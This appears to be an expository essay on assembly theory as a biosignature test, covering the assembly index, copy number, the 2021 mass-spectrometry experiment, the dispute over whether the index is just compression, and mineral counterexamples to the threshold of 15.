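The *assembly index* of an object is the smallest number of joining steps that can build it from basic parts. Each step joins two pieces, and pieces already built can be reused at no extra cost. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, use short words as examples. The word zbzbzc takes four steps:

1. z + b = zb
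2. zb + zb = zbzb
3. zbzb + z = zbzbz
4. zbzbz + c = zbzbzc

The word zzzbbc has the same letters but takes five steps, as many as adding the letters one at a time.

If 0 and 1 are the basic parts, we can build B, the run of 1,000 ones, in 12 joins. Three joins make a run of five ones, by way of two and four. Repeating those three steps with the run of five as the starting piece gives 25 ones, repeating them again gives 125, and three doublings give 1,000. A, the record of fair tosses, almost certainly needs more than 90 joins. At the kth join, there are k + 1 pieces to choose from for each side, so 90 joins can produce fewer than 2^932 different strings, a tiny share of the 2^1000 possible strings of A's length.

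C, the digits of π, probably has an index about as high as A's, because joins can reuse pieces already built but can't calculate digits. Kempes and colleagues defend this feature with the example of a chain molecule that spells out the first 100 digits of e. A short program can compute those digits, but it can't help the molecule form without a computer to run it, and the evolution of life is the only process known to have built computers. The index is therefore like a description length on a very limited machine. *Formalising the Pathways to Life Using Assembly Spaces*, an earlier paper from Cronin and Walker's group, calls the approach "in some ways analogous to Kolmogorov complexity" but notes that the index is computable for every finite object.

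### Copy number

A high index alone is not evidence of selection, since coin tosses also produce it. Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, therefore combine it with the *copy number*, the number of identical copies in the sample:

Assembly = Σ e^(a_i) × (n_i − 1) / N.

Here a_i is the index of the ith kind of object, n_i is its copy number and N is the total number of objects. An object with only one copy adds nothing to the sum. Suppose a sample of a million molecules contains 100 copies of a molecule with an index of 15, and the rest are copies of one with an index of 5. The 100 copies contribute about 324 to the sum, and the 999,900 contribute about 148. The formula is meant to measure how much selection the sample required, but this interpretation is a conjecture.

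The argument that many copies of a molecule imply a cause is stronger than the formula. If chance produces a certain molecule once in 10^23 tries, a mole of molecules, about 6 × 10^23, would contain about six copies. If the copies formed independently, the probability of finding 10,000 copies would be below one in 10^27,000. Something must therefore have made the later copies much easier to produce than the first.

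Many copies of an intricate object also rule out some simple mechanisms. A thousand copies of A and a thousand copies of B both have a randomness deficiency of nearly a million bits against fair tosses. But a two-headed coin can produce the copies of B, while a process that keeps producing A has to store A's bits in some form. Many copies of an object with a high index therefore suggest that something like a gene or a template is storing information. Copies of C are an exception, because a short calculation could replace the store. The store doesn't need a goal, since a photocopier could also reproduce A.

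"Selection" has an equally broad meaning in assembly theory. In one simulation by Sharma and colleagues, the process without selection repeatedly joined two random chains, while the process with selection joined the newest chain to a random one. The second process reached a higher index, although its rule did not rank the chains by any objective. Kempes and colleagues count even simple differences in reaction rates as a form of selection. The theory detects a bias in what gets built but, as Jaeger writes in the essay *Assembly Theory*, makes no assumptions about what is being selected or how.

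### The 2021 experiment

Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021) first estimated what undirected chemistry could produce in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*. They took chemical bonds as the basic parts and modeled random building as a walk along a tree whose branches are possible joins. Some joins were up to 10,000 times as likely as others. After simulating three million trees, they concluded that a molecule with an assembly index between 15 and 20 would form by chance about once in 10^23 tries. This model serves as the null distribution, but it leaves out details of real reactions, such as the stability of particular bonds.

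Next they used tandem mass spectrometry to estimate the index of an unknown molecule. The instrument selects molecules of one mass, breaks them up and records the masses of the fragments as a series of peaks. A molecule made of many different parts should give more peaks than one made of repeated parts. For more than 100 known molecules, the number of peaks correlated with the calculated index at 0.89.

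They then tested mixtures. In each one, the instrument broke up the molecules that gave the 15 strongest signals, mostly within a fixed range of masses. They used the highest estimated assembly index as the index of the whole sample.

- The living samples included bacteria, yeast, seawater, beer and Scottish whisky.
- The lifeless samples included extracts of quartz and granite, and mixtures from experiments that imitate chemistry before life.
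- Coal and burned yeast represented dead material.
- The blind samples included a piece of the Murchison meteorite, sediment from a bay and biological material about 14 million years old.

Only material from living things gave estimates above about 15. Marshall and colleagues report that the method detected biological molecules even in the 14-million-year-old material. The bay sediment and some of the whisky fell below that threshold, so a low reading is not evidence that a sample is lifeless.

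It is encouraging that the test gave no false alarms, but a small set of samples can't establish a low error rate. A test that gives no false alarms on 20 lifeless samples, for example, could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The experiment also didn't measure copy numbers separately. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) explains that a molecule must be abundant for a mass spectrometer to detect it, so in practice the test is a threshold on the index alone.

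### The dispute over compression

Hector Zenil, who helped develop the coding theorem method, is among assembly theory's main critics. *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory* (Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues, 2024), which he coauthored, applies ordinary compressors to the 2021 data. For 99 molecules, the results of LZW, a Lempel-Ziv compressor, had a correlation of 0.87 with the assembly index. For 18 of the mixtures, the correlation was 0.90 with run-length coding, which just replaces repeated symbols with a count. Uthamacumaran and colleagues conclude that compressors separate living from nonliving samples at least as well as the index does.

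Two 2024 papers argue that the index is a form of compression. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* calls the length of the shortest building route a loose upper bound on an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* describes the index as indistinguishable from popular compressors like ZIP.

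Kempes and colleagues reply with counterexamples. The words zbzbzc and zzzbbc have the same letter frequencies, so they have the same entropy and Huffman-coded length, but their assembly indices differ. The index also grows differently from LZW's output, since ten steps of LZW can cover a run of at most 55 identical letters, while ten joins can build a run of 1,024.

They also argue that the high correlations mostly reflect size, because nearly every measure of complexity is higher for larger objects. To remove this effect, they rearranged the 16 letters of "aaaaaabbbbbbcccc" and found a correlation of only 0.25 between LZW and the index across the rearrangements.

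Kempes and colleagues offer a proof that finding the assembly index of a string is NP-complete. Common compressors run quickly, so the two calculations can't be equivalent if P ≠ NP. *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt at such a proof broke the theory's rules by allowing only a preset list of joining steps.

The counterexamples show that the index differs from these compressors. But a list of joins that rebuilds an object is a description of it, so the index still measures compressibility in a broader sense. Kempes and colleagues accept that it may be mathematically equivalent to some ideal compression method, though they say its purpose is to describe a physical property. *Assembly Spaces* (Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which Walker coauthored, uses formal grammar algorithms to put bounds on the index. These algorithms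 build long strings from reusable pieces and are also used in data compression.

For detection, it matters more which measure misclassifies fewer samples. A correlation on 16-letter words or 18 mixtures cannot show this. A fair comparison would set a threshold for each measure in advance and count the errors on a new set of blind samples.

There is a good practical argument for the index. Chemists can estimate it from physical measurements, whereas a molecule's compressed length can depend on how the molecule is written as text. Kempes and colleagues say that using measurements avoids the arbitrary choice of a universal machine. However, someone still has to choose the basic parts, and this choice became central to the next dispute.

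### Minerals above the threshold

In *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024) looked for lifeless structures with a high index. They studied clusters of metal, oxygen and other atoms that are thought to form in water or molten rock and then become part of a crystal. They calculated each index exactly and also by a simpler method, which usually gives higher values, because the 2021 experiment had used the simpler one.

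| Mineral containing the cluster | Index by the 2021 method | Exact index |
|---|---|---|
| Fluor-uvite | 14 | 11 |
| Vanarsite | 16 | 11 |
| Paddlewheelite | 17 | 13 |
| Ewingite | 20 | 18 |
| Ilmajokite | 21 | 18 |

The exact values are low for such large clusters because the clusters are symmetric. The fluor-uvite cluster, for example, has more than 100 bonds but consists of three identical pieces, each containing further repeats. Ewingite and ilmajokite still exceed 15 by both methods. Hazen and colleagues add that the equivalent threshold for exact values is probably 13 or 14, because the threshold of 15 came from the simpler method.

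In *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life*, Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024) reply that the threshold of 15 was an experimental result for organic molecules held together by covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. They expect other materials to have other thresholds, just as using atoms instead of bonds as the basic parts would change the index. They also say that the mineral clusters take so many different forms in solution that counting identical copies is probably impossible. Hazen's team had calculated the indices but not measured them.

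In *Reply to ‘Experimental measurement of assembly indices are required’* (2024), Hazen, Burns and colleagues say that the bonds in their clusters are largely covalent too. Crystals of these minerals grow up to a millimeter across, which suggests at least a billion copies of each cluster in the solution. They also point out that if the theory applies only to organic molecules, it can't be the sole basis of a test for unknown forms of life.

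Kempes and colleagues later dismissed the counterexamples, arguing that they concern idealized unit cells, the repeating blocks of a crystal, and that defects prevent real crystals from containing identical copies. Defects are a real problem for unit cells, which *Quantifying the Complexity of Materials with Assembly Theory* (2025) discusses. But Hazen's team had analyzed separate clusters, so this reply does not apply to their counterexamples.

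A more serious complication is that life may have contributed to the minerals. Photosynthesis added oxygen to Earth's atmosphere, which helped minerals such as ewingite to form. Hazen's team first listed ilmajokite among the minerals that form without biological influence, but in the rejoinder they accept that their earlier work had described both ilmajokite and ewingite as biologically mediated. They answer that microbes did not build the clusters and that a lifeless planet with similar oxidizing conditions could also produce them.

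The mineral clusters therefore show that 15 is not a universal limit, but they do not refute the 2021 result for organic molecules. Hazen's team still supports the central idea. They suggest that the limit for lifeless mineral clusters is below 25 and that some biological molecules far exceed it.

### Newer measurements and the missing baseline

The 2021 method requires isolating a molecule and then breaking it up in a separate step, which many spacecraft instruments can't do. Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, trained a machine-learning model on data for 32,603 molecules to estimate the index from simpler spectra. Its typical error was about 20 percent, or three steps for a molecule with an index of 15. The model tended to underestimate high values, which makes false alarms less likely. In simulated spectra,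 changing the energy of the collisions that break up the molecules almost doubled one measure of the model's error.

The paper also gives an example where the assembly index avoids a likely false positive. Benzo(j)fluoranthene, a molecule of connected carbon rings, is found in meteorites. Its Bertz score, an older measure of complexity, is as high as that of a typical molecule with an assembly index of 15, but its assembly index is only 6 because its parts repeat.

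A broader comparison is less convincing. Rutter and colleagues report that the older scores would give false-positive rates of 17 to 32 percent where the assembly index gives almost none. But they calculated these rates by treating the index's own classification as correct, and all the molecules came from a database of natural products. The rates therefore measure how often the scores disagree with the index, rather than how often they misclassify products of lifeless chemistry as signs of life.

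They also found that molecules in PubChem, a general chemical database, tend to have a higher assembly index than natural products with the same number of bonds. PubChem includes many synthetic drugs, so it does not show what chemistry can produce without life. A molecule with a high index may have been made by either a chemist or a living cell.

The test still lacks a thorough survey of chemistry without life. Uthamacumaran and colleagues warn that a complex natural catalyst could favor an intricate molecule and produce a false positive. *Spatial Patterning and Selection* (2025) describes a simulation designed to examine whether uneven surroundings, such as porous rock, raise the assembly index of molecules without life.

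Saturn's moon Titan is rich in organic compounds. Chemists have made organic crystals under Titan-like conditions, and Hazen's team estimates their assembly indices at 5 to 10 but suspects that much more complex ones exist there. If a probe on Titan found an abundant molecule with an index of 18, we could rule out that it formed through a series of independent accidents. To attribute it to life, we would also need to know what Titan's chemistry can produce without life.
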